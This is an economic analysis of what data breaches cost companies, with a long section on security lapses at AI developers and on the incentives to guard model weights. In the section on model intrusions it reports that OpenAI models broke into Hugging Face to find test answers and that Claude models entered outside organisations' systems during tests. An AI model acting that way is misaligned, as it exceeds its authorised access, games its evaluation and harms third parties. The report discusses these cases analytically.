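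The fall in share-price reactions after 2001 is often taken as a sign that investors had got used to breaches. Gordon and colleagues found in 2011 that breaches after the September 11 attacks brought smaller losses than earlier ones. They suggest that investors kept reading about breaches that did no devastating harm and lowered their estimates of the cost. They offer two possible reasons: companies had become better at recovering, and customers had become less likely to leave.

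Both reasons would make a breach less costly, whether or not it revealed anything about the company's security. The smaller reactions therefore fit the low-cost explanation at least as well. The dot-com boom had also ended by then, so the later sample may contain fewer internet companies whose value depended on uncertain future growth. Maréchal and colleagues found no trend in reactions between 2012 and 2022, even though breaches were constantly in the news.

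The results for competitors are better evidence. In Haislip and colleagues' sample, competitors' shares fell almost as much over three days as the breached companies' did. Over 16 days, competitors' shares fell by 0.76% and the breached companies' by about 0.5%. Investors apparently learned something about the industry but little specific to the breached company. However, the breached companies' returns are so noisy that a true gap of half a percentage point could have gone unnoticed.

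A breach may show that security is bad across an industry without showing that the breached company is worse than its competitors. If every hospital neglects computer security, a breach at one gives patients no reason to prefer another, and those who also face switching costs will stay where they are. The reputational penalty can then disappear in industries where every company spends too little on security.

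### Risk already in the share price

An investor who expects a breach pays less for the shares beforehand, so the later news moves the price only to the extent that it is a surprise. If investors put the probability of a breach at q, and a breach would cut the company's value by V, the news lowers the share price by

(1 − q) × V.

Investors' expectation of a breach explains a small fall in the share price only if they already thought a breach very likely. At the annual probability of 0.47% in the 2018 draft by Kamiya and colleagues, the price would still fall by 99.5% of the loss when the news came out. Even if investors saw a 40% chance of an attack, as Amir and colleagues estimate for companies that disclose, the price would fall by 60% of the loss. For a 3% loss to cause only a 0.3% fall, investors would have to be 90% sure of a breach beforehand.

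Cyber risk can also make capital more expensive. Investors can protect themselves against one company's bad luck by holding shares in many companies, but this doesn't protect them against attacks that hurt many companies at once, so they may require an extra average return, called a *risk premium*, to hold shares in companies exposed to such attacks.

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 billion a year forever. If they require a return of 8%, the company is worth $5 billion ÷ 0.08 = $62.5 billion. If cyber risk raises the required return to 8.5%, the company's value falls to $58.8 billion, and its owners lose $3.7 billion without any breach. A later breach that cuts the share price by 0.3% costs them another $176 million. An event study would detect at most the $176 million. The higher required return also makes fewer investments worthwhile, because a project that needs $1 billion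 of new capital must now earn $85 million a year instead of $80 million.

To look for such a premium, researchers score companies on their exposure before any breach, sort them by score and compare their later returns. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020) based their scores on the section of American annual reports where companies describe their main risks. They reasoned that companies with similar exposure describe it in similar words. For each company, they counted how often each of 3,210 word roots appeared in its passages on cyber risk. They measured how closely these counts matched those of companies that had suffered a major attack in the previous year.

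The scores did predict attacks. An increase of one standard deviation nearly doubled the probability of a cyberattack on the company in the following year.

Florackis and colleagues then sorted the shares into three groups every quarter: companies that disclosed no cyber risk, and the lower- and higher-scoring halves of the rest. Between March 2008 and March 2019, the no-disclosure group earned an average of 0.17% a month more than a risk-free investment, and the higher-scoring half earned 0.84% more. The gap is as much as 8.3% a year.

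Exposed companies tend to be young, fast-growing users of technology, and such companies did very well in those years. Their higher returns could therefore be good luck rather than compensation that investors required for cyber risk. Florackis and colleagues found that the gap remained after adjusting for size, profitability and other characteristics. Exposed companies' shares also did badly on days when Google searches about hackers and data breaches jumped, as expected if the higher returns compensate for cyber risk. When SolarWinds disclosed its breach in December 2020, shares in highly exposed companies did 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points worse than others over three days.

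Later studies mostly find a premium too, using different measures of exposure:

- In *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024), Celeny and Maréchal compared annual reports with a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Average returns above the risk-free rate rose steadily from 0.88% a month in the least exposed fifth of companies to 1.44% in the most exposed.
- *The Cyber Risk Premium* predicts attacks from companies' characteristics. Companies with a higher predicted risk earned higher returns, and when their shares did badly, funds that invest in security companies tended to do well.
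- Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, scored 13,000 companies in 85 countries by what their managers told investors in quarterly calls. They found that exposure also affects the prices of options, including those that protect investors against a fall in the share price.

Maréchal and Monnet (2024), in *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, found a cyber risk premium in data up to 2023 but no clear effect around the SolarWinds breach. They also describe a study by Liu, Marsh and Xiao in which companies more sensitive to news of cybercrime later earned lower returns.

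A cyber risk premium probably exists, but 8.3% a year is far too high to be the extra return that investors require. In the example above, a premium of that size would raise the required return from 8% to 16.3% and halve the company's value, to about $31 billion. Investors probably don't discount ordinary technology companies that steeply for the risk of being hacked. Share prices also fall when investors start to demand a higher return, and worry about hacking grew throughout this period, so exposed shares should have done badly for some of it. The studies cover many of the same companies and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

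Even a premium of half a percentage point would give a company a much stronger reason to improve its security than the fall after a breach does, provided investors notice the improvement. Some evidence suggests they might. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* describes a 2010 study by Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, in which companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their security had higher market values. But better-run companies may be more willing to disclose, which would produce the same result. According to *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, the credit-rating agency Moody's has also started to take cyber risk into account.

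### Insurance

Insurance premiums are another cost that companies pay before a breach. In American, Canadian and British data, average payouts cover close to 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized companies, according to Pain and Romanosky. But only about 10% of such companies worldwide have cyber insurance. Florackis and colleagues found that about 8% of American listed companies' annual reports mentioned insurance when discussing cyber risk, and almost all of those described the cover as partial.

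If insurers absorb losses that shareholders would otherwise bear, insurers' shares should fall when breaches become public. Haislip and colleagues found that shares in insurers with large cyber businesses did fall. The result is tentative, since they identified only ten such insurers, and a single claim is tiny compared with the value of a company like AIG or Chubb. If the fall is real, investors probably expected more claims in future.

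The effect of insurance on security spending depends on how insurers set premiums. The company in the earlier example would lose $20 million in a breach and spends $1 million on security. If an insurer covers half the loss for a fixed premium, the company has only $10 million at stake and does best to spend about $0.4 million. If the premium always equals the expected payout, better security lowers the premium, and the company still spends $1 million.

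Real premiums fall in between. Pain and Romanosky report that insurers struggle to tell how risky each customer is, so their terms don't always reward better security. But insurers require basic protections, and in a 2024 survey 76% of companies said they had increased their security spending to apply for cover. In a 2016 passage quoted by OODA Loop, Romanosky reported seeing no evidence that insurance was improving companies' security. The 2024 survey is a modest reason to be more hopeful now, but companies may have bought only what the application form asked about.

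### Which explanations imply underspending

Suppose a breach lowers the market value of a $50 billion company by 0.3%, or $150 million. Each row of this table uses invented figures that would produce that loss.

| Explanation | Company's full loss | Outsiders' loss | Does the company underspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach is cheap | $150 million | $0 | No |
| Others bear the harm | $150 million | $850 million | Yes |
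| Investors saw a 40% chance of the breach | $250 million | $0 | No |
| Investors underestimate the damage | $450 million | $0 | Only if managers make the same mistake |
| An insurer pays half | $300 million | $0, apart from the insurer's payout | Yes, if the premium ignores security |

A higher cost of capital doesn't imply underspending either, because it is a private cost on top of the $150 million and gives the company more reason to protect itself. But it reflects only what investors stand to lose, so a company can pay a substantial risk premium and still ignore most of the harm it does to outsiders.

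Whether the lack of a reputational penalty weakens a company's incentives depends on whom the breach harms. If it harms only the company, the company's own losses already give it the right incentive. If it also harms customers, the threat of losing them is one of the few things that could make the company take customers' losses into account, and without that threat it will probably spend too little on security.

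The evidence is strongest for two explanations, which often apply together. Breaches cost companies little directly, and the harm falls on outsiders. A breach can cost a company little because others bear the losses, and a small fall in the share price doesn't show whether this happened or whether the breach did little harm to anyone.

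## Security lapses at AI companies

The evidence so far comes mostly from retailers, hospitals, banks and software makers. AI developers have also had security lapses, but too few for a meaningful average, and nearly all happened while the companies were private and had no daily share price. The evidence on AI developers is therefore limited to case reports, which don't show what would have happened without the lapse.

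News reports use the word "breach" for several quite different events:

- *Leaked information*: outsiders learn something about a company's products, staff or customers.
- *Unauthorised use*: outsiders run a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can cut them off.
- *A model's intrusion*: a developer's own model breaks into someone else's systems.
- *Copied weights*: outsiders hold the model itself, and the developer can't take it back.

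| Incident | Type | When the public learned | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA | Copied weights | March 2023 | Questions from two senators |
| Mistral's older model | Copied weights | January 2024 | None reported |
| OpenAI's staff forum | Leaked information | July 2024 | None reported among customers |
| Anthropic's draft posts and source code | Leaked information | March 2026 | None reported among customers |
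| Mercor, a supplier | Leaked information | Spring 2026 | Class actions; Meta paused its contracts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unauthorised use | April 2026 | None reported among customers |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | A model's intrusion | July 2026 | Delayed training at OpenAI; repairs at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models at four organisations | A model's intrusion | July to September 2026 | A reported pause in training |
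| Anthropic's business systems | Leaked information | October 2026 | An investigation in South Korea |

### Leaked information

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

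Customers couldn't react to OpenAI's breach until they learned of it, more than a year after it happened. Three months after the news came out, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The breach is sometimes linked to the departure of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee who had warned that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information and said his security warnings played no part, which he disputed.

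Anthropic's first lapses of 2026 were accidents. In March, journalists found draft blog posts about Claude Mythos, a model the company had not yet announced, among files that anyone could open. Days later, Anthropic mistakenly published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Competitors could study the code, so part of any loss to Anthropic was a gain for them.

The leaked posts may have helped Anthropic by advertising the model. When the company announced Mythos in early April, it offered the model to only about 40 organisations for defensive security work, with Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among its partners. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an AI professor who thought this approach would appeal strongly to companies' security chiefs. One would expect these customers to care most about a supplier leaving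 its own files publicly accessible.

The October incident exposed more information. Cathedral, a security start-up in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, accessed some of the company's sales, personnel and IT systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models among the information exposed. Anthropic said Cathedral had not accessed customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

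Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications of the break-in and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to Phoenix's Chinese report *AI Start-up Says It Broke into Anthropic's Internal Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026).

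On October 10, Anthropic noticed an intrusion that had leaked data from about 100 Korean business accounts, including names, email addresses, and usage and spending figures. The public learned of it on October 26. Seo and Choi (2026), in the Korean article *Anthropic Reported Leak 21 Days After Discovering It*, found that the company told South Korea's privacy regulator on October 31 and its customers on November 7. Korean law generally allows 72 hours for each notification. The regulator opened a formal investigation on November 10.

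The maximum fine for each delay is 30 million won, or about $40,000 for both. Anthropic took in that much revenue every 40 seconds, on average, in the first half of 2026. In 2023 the same regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,500, for reporting a ChatGPT leak late. A fine for inadequate protection of the data could be far larger, as SK Telecom's was, but such small penalties for late reporting give a large developer almost no reason to report on time.

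Corporate customers seem to have reacted by checking their own exposure. The Korean article *Companies Using Claude Anxious After Account Leak* (Choi, 2026) reports that the shopping company CJ OnStyle had confirmed it was not affected. Samsung SDS, which provides Claude to about 70,000 staff at Samsung companies, said it couldn't confirm whether it was affected. Another customer was waiting for the results of Anthropic's investigation. None of them announced that it was leaving, but the interviews took place only four days after Anthropic notified customers, and business customers rarely leave that quickly.

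### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because the model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group, including a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors, had been using it without permission. The group reportedly gave it only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the incident may have exposed other Anthropic models.

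The harm was apparently small because of what these users chose to do with the model. If they had used it to attack other companies, most of the damage would have been an external cost. The incident is therefore weak evidence of the average cost of such a lapse, to Anthropic or anyone else.

Anthropic also had little revenue from Mythos to lose at the time. According to Nolan, it had promised to cover the first $100 million of the invited organisations' costs.

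Two months later the company suffered a much more visible commercial setback. It switched off Mythos and Fable 5, its main new commercial model, for all users worldwide to comply with a US government order, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the withdrawal to concern that hackers could use such models to find weaknesses quickly. The April incident may have added to that concern, but Fatimah doesn't connect the two. If the incident influenced the government, the shutdown was part of the incident's private cost to the company, and probably the largest part.

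### When a developer's model breaks into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Over a weekend, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and told the public the next day.

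Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and data that its users share. OpenAI later added that its models had copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Private and external costs are easier to separate in this incident than in most breaches, because the company with the weak controls was not the company whose data was taken. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised all its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models for defensive work. No lawsuit or compensation payment seems to have followed. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly praised OpenAI's cooperation,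 according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The incident harmed OpenAI itself mostly by slowing its research. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that it delayed important training runs, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and committed more computing power to monitoring. The incident did not affect customers' data or interrupt OpenAI's products.

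Delays like these can be expensive. OpenAI had reported annualized revenue of $25 billion in February, or about $480 million a week. If the delayed training would eventually have raised sales by a tenth, each week's delay cost about $48 million in revenue. That loss would not appear in an event study or a survey of breach costs. OpenAI also incurred much of this cost by choice, and a developer that feared falling behind its competitors might accept less of it.

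Anthropic had similar incidents. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and two of the three had not noticed (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Victims can't demand compensation for an intrusion they haven't noticed, so without its disclosure Anthropic would have borne none of the cost to them.

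According to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic temporarily halted training in response. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so this detail is less certain than OpenAI's account of its own delays. In early September, Anthropic also introduced a service for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data (Kovacs, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic may have been trying to reassure customers, but it may equally have planned the service before the incidents.

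### Copied weights

Two older cases involved model weights. In the first, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to download them on the forum 4chan. Meta kept giving researchers access. In June, two US senators wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what the company had done to prevent misuse.

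Meta was a listed company, but its share price is a poor test of whether investors penalized it for the leak. It earned almost all its revenue from advertising and nothing from selling LLaMA, and it was worth more than $400 billion. Even a loss of $1 billion would have been under 0.3% of its value, far too little to detect. The leak may also have helped Meta. Programmers soon adapted LLaMA to run on ordinary laptops, which made it a standard starting point for other people's work. In July Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

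The second case was even milder. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model. An employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy. Mistral released a stronger model the following month, and in June it raised €600 million at almost three times its valuation of the previous December.

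Neither case is a good guide to what happens when someone steals weights that a developer has kept to itself. Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, and both also gave other models away as part of their business. A company whose revenue depends on being the only seller of its best model could lose more from a theft.

No theft of a leading developer's secret weights seems to have become public since. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because such thefts can easily stay secret. OpenAI's July incident suggests that such a theft is a realistic danger. OpenAI's models gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company responded partly by tightening access to weights.

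### Valuations and fast growth

Anthropic's valuation more than doubled during its run of lapses in the spring of 2026. In April the company was valued at about $380 billion, based on a funding round in February. By early June, after both leaks and the unauthorised use of Mythos, it was valued at $965 billion. The lapses may still have cost its owners money despite this rise.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the valuations. If the $965 billion includes the $65 billion that Anthropic had just raised, as such figures usually do, investors valued the existing business at $900 billion. If the lapses had reduced its value by 5%, it would have been worth about $947 billion without them, and the owners would have lost $47 billion, far more than Equifax's shareholders did. The valuation would still have more than doubled, and nobody could detect the loss from the two figures.

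The leaks' effect on revenue is also hard to detect. Nolan put Anthropic's *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $30 billion in early April. That was 58% more than a month earlier, which implies about $19 billion then. If the leaks had reduced the April figure by $1 billion, growth without them would have been 63%. No forecast is precise enough to distinguish 58% from 63%. The leaks also came late in March, so most of their effect would have appeared in later months, when revenue was still climbing. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

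Profits are not a useful measure of the penalty for a breach either. Stan reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. A breach that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would be hard to detect in losses that large.

The private cost of a breach could also be small while growth lasts. A developer without enough computing power to serve everyone who wants its models can replace a customer who leaves with one who is waiting. A researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs told Nolan that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer Mythos widely. A developer in that position might not lose sales until supply caught up with demand, even if a loss of trust drove away many customers.

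Anthropic could measure the effect much better because it knows which Korean accounts the October leak exposed. It could compare those accounts' spending over the next year with that of similar Korean customers whose details were not exposed, much as Janakiraman and colleagues did with a retailer's customers.

### Private funding rounds and share prices

A private company's valuation is the price per share in its latest funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. A few investors negotiate that price, usually months after the previous round. They often receive special rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold at a low price, so they may pay more than an ordinary share is worth. The valuation doesn't change between rounds, so it can't reflect bad news until the next one.

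If a breach makes investors nervous, a private company can also postpone fundraising until they calm down, keeping its old valuation in the meantime. A company that needs cash urgently can't do this, but the leading AI developers have had plenty of willing investors. The public therefore sees the rounds that succeed and rarely hears about investors who declined or asked for a lower price.

Anthropic lost this protection when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It had priced its shares at $83 the day before, less than four weeks after the news about Cathedral and eight days after the Korean regulator opened its investigation. Any discount investors wanted because of the incident is already included in the $83, and nobody can separate it from the other factors that affected the price.

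The company sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At a price 1% lower, it would have raised about $0.9 billion less, which is more than 20,000 times the maximum fines for late reporting. The buyers would have gained that amount at the earlier owners' expense. A developer about to sell shares therefore has an unusually strong private incentive to avoid a breach, and also to keep quiet about one if it happens.

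### Mercor and other suppliers

Mercor, a supplier that recruits people to help train AI models, suffered the heaviest visible penalty. Investors had valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Hackers reportedly took about four terabytes of its data, including recruits' profiles and personal information. Tom's Hardware reports that Mercor then faced several class actions and that Meta paused its contracts with the company. Other AI companies were reconsidering theirs.

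A supplier like Mercor depends on a few AI developers, much as American Superconductor depended on Sinovel. Anthropic, by contrast, had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in over $100,000 in the previous 12 months, according to Choi. It could therefore lose dozens of them without much effect on its revenue.

Part of the difference may come from what leaked, though. Mercor lost other people's data, which gave thousands of them grounds to sue, and it also held information that belonged to its customers. OpenAI's forum and Anthropic's source code contained mainly the companies' own secrets. A developer that leaked millions of users' conversations could also face class actions, and it might lose business customers who had entrusted it with confidential documents.

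Other suppliers seem to have faced lighter penalties. After the Cathedral incident, Anthropic switched off the software involved, then switched it back on once the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Nobody has publicly named those suppliers, so their other customers had no chance to penalize them. Mercor's penalty probably depended on the publicity, the type of data and its reliance on a few large customers, but it's impossible to tell from one case how much each factor mattered.

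Mercor's breach also harmed Anthropic, a company it worked with. According to Tom's Hardware, information from the breach helped the group that later used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission. Mercor bore some of the consequences of its weak security when Meta paused its contracts, but Meta was protecting its own secrets. It had no particular reason to seek compensation for Anthropic, a competitor.

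### Anthropic's first eleven trading days

No breach at Anthropic seems to have become public between its listing and December 4, so there is no share-price reaction to measure yet. However, the early price record shows how large a reaction would need to be for anyone to detect it.

| Date | Movement in Anthropic's shares | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Closed 17% above the offer price | First day of trading |
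| November 20 | Down more than 10% at one point | A wider fall in AI shares |
| November 24 | Down about 13% at one point | No clear cause |
| November 27 | Up 11% | A rise in the main US indexes |
| November 30 | Up 15.9% | The Nasdaq Composite index up 1.45% |
| December 3 | Up 8.3% | News about cryptography |
| December 4 | Down 5.5% in early trading | No cause reported |

The fall on November 24 took Anthropic's shares below their offer price, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear reason for it. If Anthropic had announced a breach that morning, most people would have blamed the breach. The rise on November 30 is just as hard to explain. Even if b, the share's sensitivity to the market, were as high as 2, the market's movement would account for only about 3 of the 15.9 percentage points, based on the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic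 Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

These are the days that made the news, so the shares probably moved less on other days. If the abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 8% a day, a one-day fall would have to reach about 16% to stand out from ordinary movements. F5's shares fell about 10% after it disclosed the theft of its source code, and Equifax's fell 13.7% on the first day. A fall of either size in Anthropic's shares would not be clearly distinguishable from ordinary movements. To detect an average three-day fall of 0.3%, a researcher would need about 8,500 breaches at companies with shares this volatile.

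A proper event study isn't possible yet either. Anthropic won't have the usual minimum of 100 earlier trading days until the middle of April 2027. Excitement about the listing may make the shares look more volatile during those days than they later become. The period also includes December 21, when the company will join the Nasdaq-100 share index, according to TMTPost's Chinese article *Anthropic Shares Hit New High, Then Fall 5.5%*. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares then.

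Bad security news for an AI developer won't always be easy to identify. On December 2, large technology companies, including Anthropic, called for faster adoption of new forms of encryption. US agencies said that American companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic had just published theoretical results in this area that one of its models had discovered. The next day its shares rose 8.3% to a record close, according to National Business Daily's Chinese report *Anthropic Shares Rise 8.3% to Close at Record High* (2026). That rise implies a closing price of about $121. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were up about 17% in early afternoon trading.

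The rise may have had nothing to do with the discoveries, or investors may have seen them as proof of how capable Anthropic's models are. A lapse that reveals an impressive model, as the March leak did, could likewise raise the developer's share price while making other people less safe.

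## What the evidence implies for protecting model weights

No leading AI developer is publicly known to have had secret weights stolen, so estimates of the damage from such a theft have to start from other kinds of breach and adjust for the differences. Most of these adjustments lower the developer's own estimated loss or raise the estimated harm to other people.

### How weight theft differs from other breaches

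| Difference from the breaches studied so far | Private cost | External cost |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps its copy | Falls | About the same |
| The stolen model ages quickly | Falls | Falls, but probably more slowly |
| A state may use it in secret | Falls | Rises |
| A rival may sell it | Rises | Falls, because the rival gains |
| Misuse may harm strangers | Hardly changes | Rises |

Unlike the ransomware attack on MGM, weight theft does not interrupt sales, because the developer still has its own copy. But the developer has to find out how the thief got in, and it may pause training until it has fixed the problem.

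The commercial value of a stolen model also fades quickly, because the model has to compete with newer ones. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to 12 months. With a half-life of nine months, a quarter of the lead is left after 18 months. The model may stay useful to attackers for longer, because it only has to beat the victim's defences, and many hospitals run software that is years out of date.

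As with other stolen code, the developer loses no sales when a state quietly uses a stolen model for spying. The harm falls on the people and companies that the state hacks.

A thief who wants to sell the model costs the developer much more. A rival with a copy pays for computing power but not for the research, so it can undercut the developer, much as Sinovel could stop buying from American Superconductor once it had the code. The rival gains most of what the developer loses, and customers gain from lower prices. But developers that expect rivals to copy their models have less reason to spend billions on new ones, which would eventually hurt customers.

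If a thief removes a stolen model's safeguards and uses it to attack strangers, the developer can't cut off access the way Anthropic could when a group used Mythos without permission.

The developer's loss therefore depends heavily on who steals the model. A developer has the weakest commercial reason to stop a state that wants the model for spying, and such a state is also the hardest thief to stop.

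### A hypothetical theft from a $1.5 trillion company

The figures in this example are invented, but the company is about the size of Anthropic. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (Reuters, 2026) gave the higher of two published valuations of Anthropic, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave the lower one later the same day. The share price fell between the two reports, but by far too little to explain the gap, so the valuations are probably based on different share counts.

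Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and its value would suffer a lasting fall of 1%, or $15 billion, if the public learned that someone had stolen its weights. Better security would lower the yearly chance of a theft by five percentage points, say from 8% to 3%. Half of all thefts become public. On average, the extra security saves the owners

0.05 × 0.5 × $15 billion = $375 million a year.

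Suppose also that each theft, public or secret, does an average of $200 billion of harm to other people. The same protection is then worth a further

0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion a year

to them, about 27 times what it is worth to the owners.

Whether the developer underspends depends on what the protection costs. At $300 million a year, the developer would buy it for its own benefit, and everyone else would benefit without paying. At $2 billion a year, the developer would refuse, even though the protection is worth more than $10 billion to everyone together. At $20 billion a year, refusing would also be the right decision for society.

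The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Worth to the owners, per year | Worth to others, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $375 million | $10 billion |
| Lasting loss of 0.06% | $22.5 million | $10 billion |
| Lasting loss of 0.3% | $113 million | $10 billion |
| Lasting loss of 10% | $3.75 billion | $10 billion |
| One theft in ten becomes public | $75 million | $10 billion |
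| Every theft becomes public | $750 million | $10 billion |
| External harm of $2 billion | $375 million | $100 million |
| External harm of $5 trillion | $375 million | $250 billion |

Shares fell by 0.06% on average among the larger companies in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample of widely reported incidents, and by about 0.3% in the biggest samples. F5's shares fell by about 10% the day after it disclosed the theft of its source code. The evidence on breaches therefore leaves the size of a developer's incentive to protect its model weights uncertain by a factor of more than 150.

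The external harm is even less certain. An average of $200 billion per theft is about two to four times the damage that the Council of Economic Advisers attributed to all hostile cyber activity in the United States in 2016. Ten thefts could produce that average if nine were harmless and one did $2 trillion of damage. The estimate should leave out any harm the thief could have done with a model that is free to download. If open models are only months behind, a stolen model adds to the danger mainly until they catch up.

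With the starting figures, the protection is worth more to others than to the owners only if the average harm is above $7.5 billion. Someone who expects most stolen models to do little extra damage can reasonably conclude that developers' own losses give them most of the incentive they need, but someone who thinks a stolen model could help to start a pandemic can't conclude this.

### Do developers underspend against states?

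People who think developers spend too little on security usually start from RAND's 2024 study of weight security, whose co-authors include the chief executive of the security company Irregular. The study, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not states.

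Stopping the most capable states would require level 5 security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the summary of a talk, estimates that reaching this level could take five years of research and massive investment. Companies have little reason to pay for that themselves, so the talk concludes that governments probably need to help. The threat is also growing. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike that shows China-linked hacking rising by 150% in 2024.

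Weak defences against states don't prove that developers underspend, because the drawbacks of strong defences might outweigh the benefits. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main drawback of security is lost speed, because restricting access to the weights leaves fewer employees able to work on the model. He wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that slowed its research by half would lose its place. He also points out that a hacked company may face no penalty if the public never finds out.

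Brundage still thinks weights are worth protecting, because they are easier to guard than most secrets. The files run to terabytes, and few people, even researchers, need direct access to them. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves its data centres while letting people use the model normally. A later RAND report likewise contrasts weights with *algorithmic insights*, the techniques behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. If guarding weights alone is fairly cheap, it is more likely to be a protection that society would want but a developer would refuse to pay for.

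Some of the research would also help competitors. A company that works out how to run a huge model on tamper-resistant chips can't easily keep all the benefit to itself. Brundage suggests that governments and charities should pay for part of this work, as governments do for other research.

An article in War on the Rocks describes an April 2025 report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which concluded that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important AI secrets, including model weights. If weights have been stolen, the thefts have cost developers little, since their valuations have risen sharply in the meantime. Outsiders have also not traced any harm to the thefts. This would support a low estimate of the private cost of theft and, somewhat more weakly, a lower estimate of the external cost.

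In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven American systems of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The organisations that set up these systems believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate security. They may well have been right, but their belief isn't a measurement, and a chemical plant's incentives differ from an AI developer's.

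Mitch and his co-authors compare four approaches to regulating AI. They rate self-regulation lowest for security and think only government-enforced rules could set a standard high enough to defend against attacks by states. They also expect such rules to impose the highest costs on the industry. In their view, the choice depends partly on whether market incentives are strong enough, a question that breach penalties might help to answer.

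Making developers pay for the harm would directly raise their private cost. In the example, if courts made the developer pay 5% of the $200 billion, the protection would be worth another $500 million a year to the developer's owners. But a developer can't pay more than it is worth. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagines an attacker using an AI model to do $5 trillion of damage when the developer is worth $800 billion. Even a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for at most 30% of that damage.

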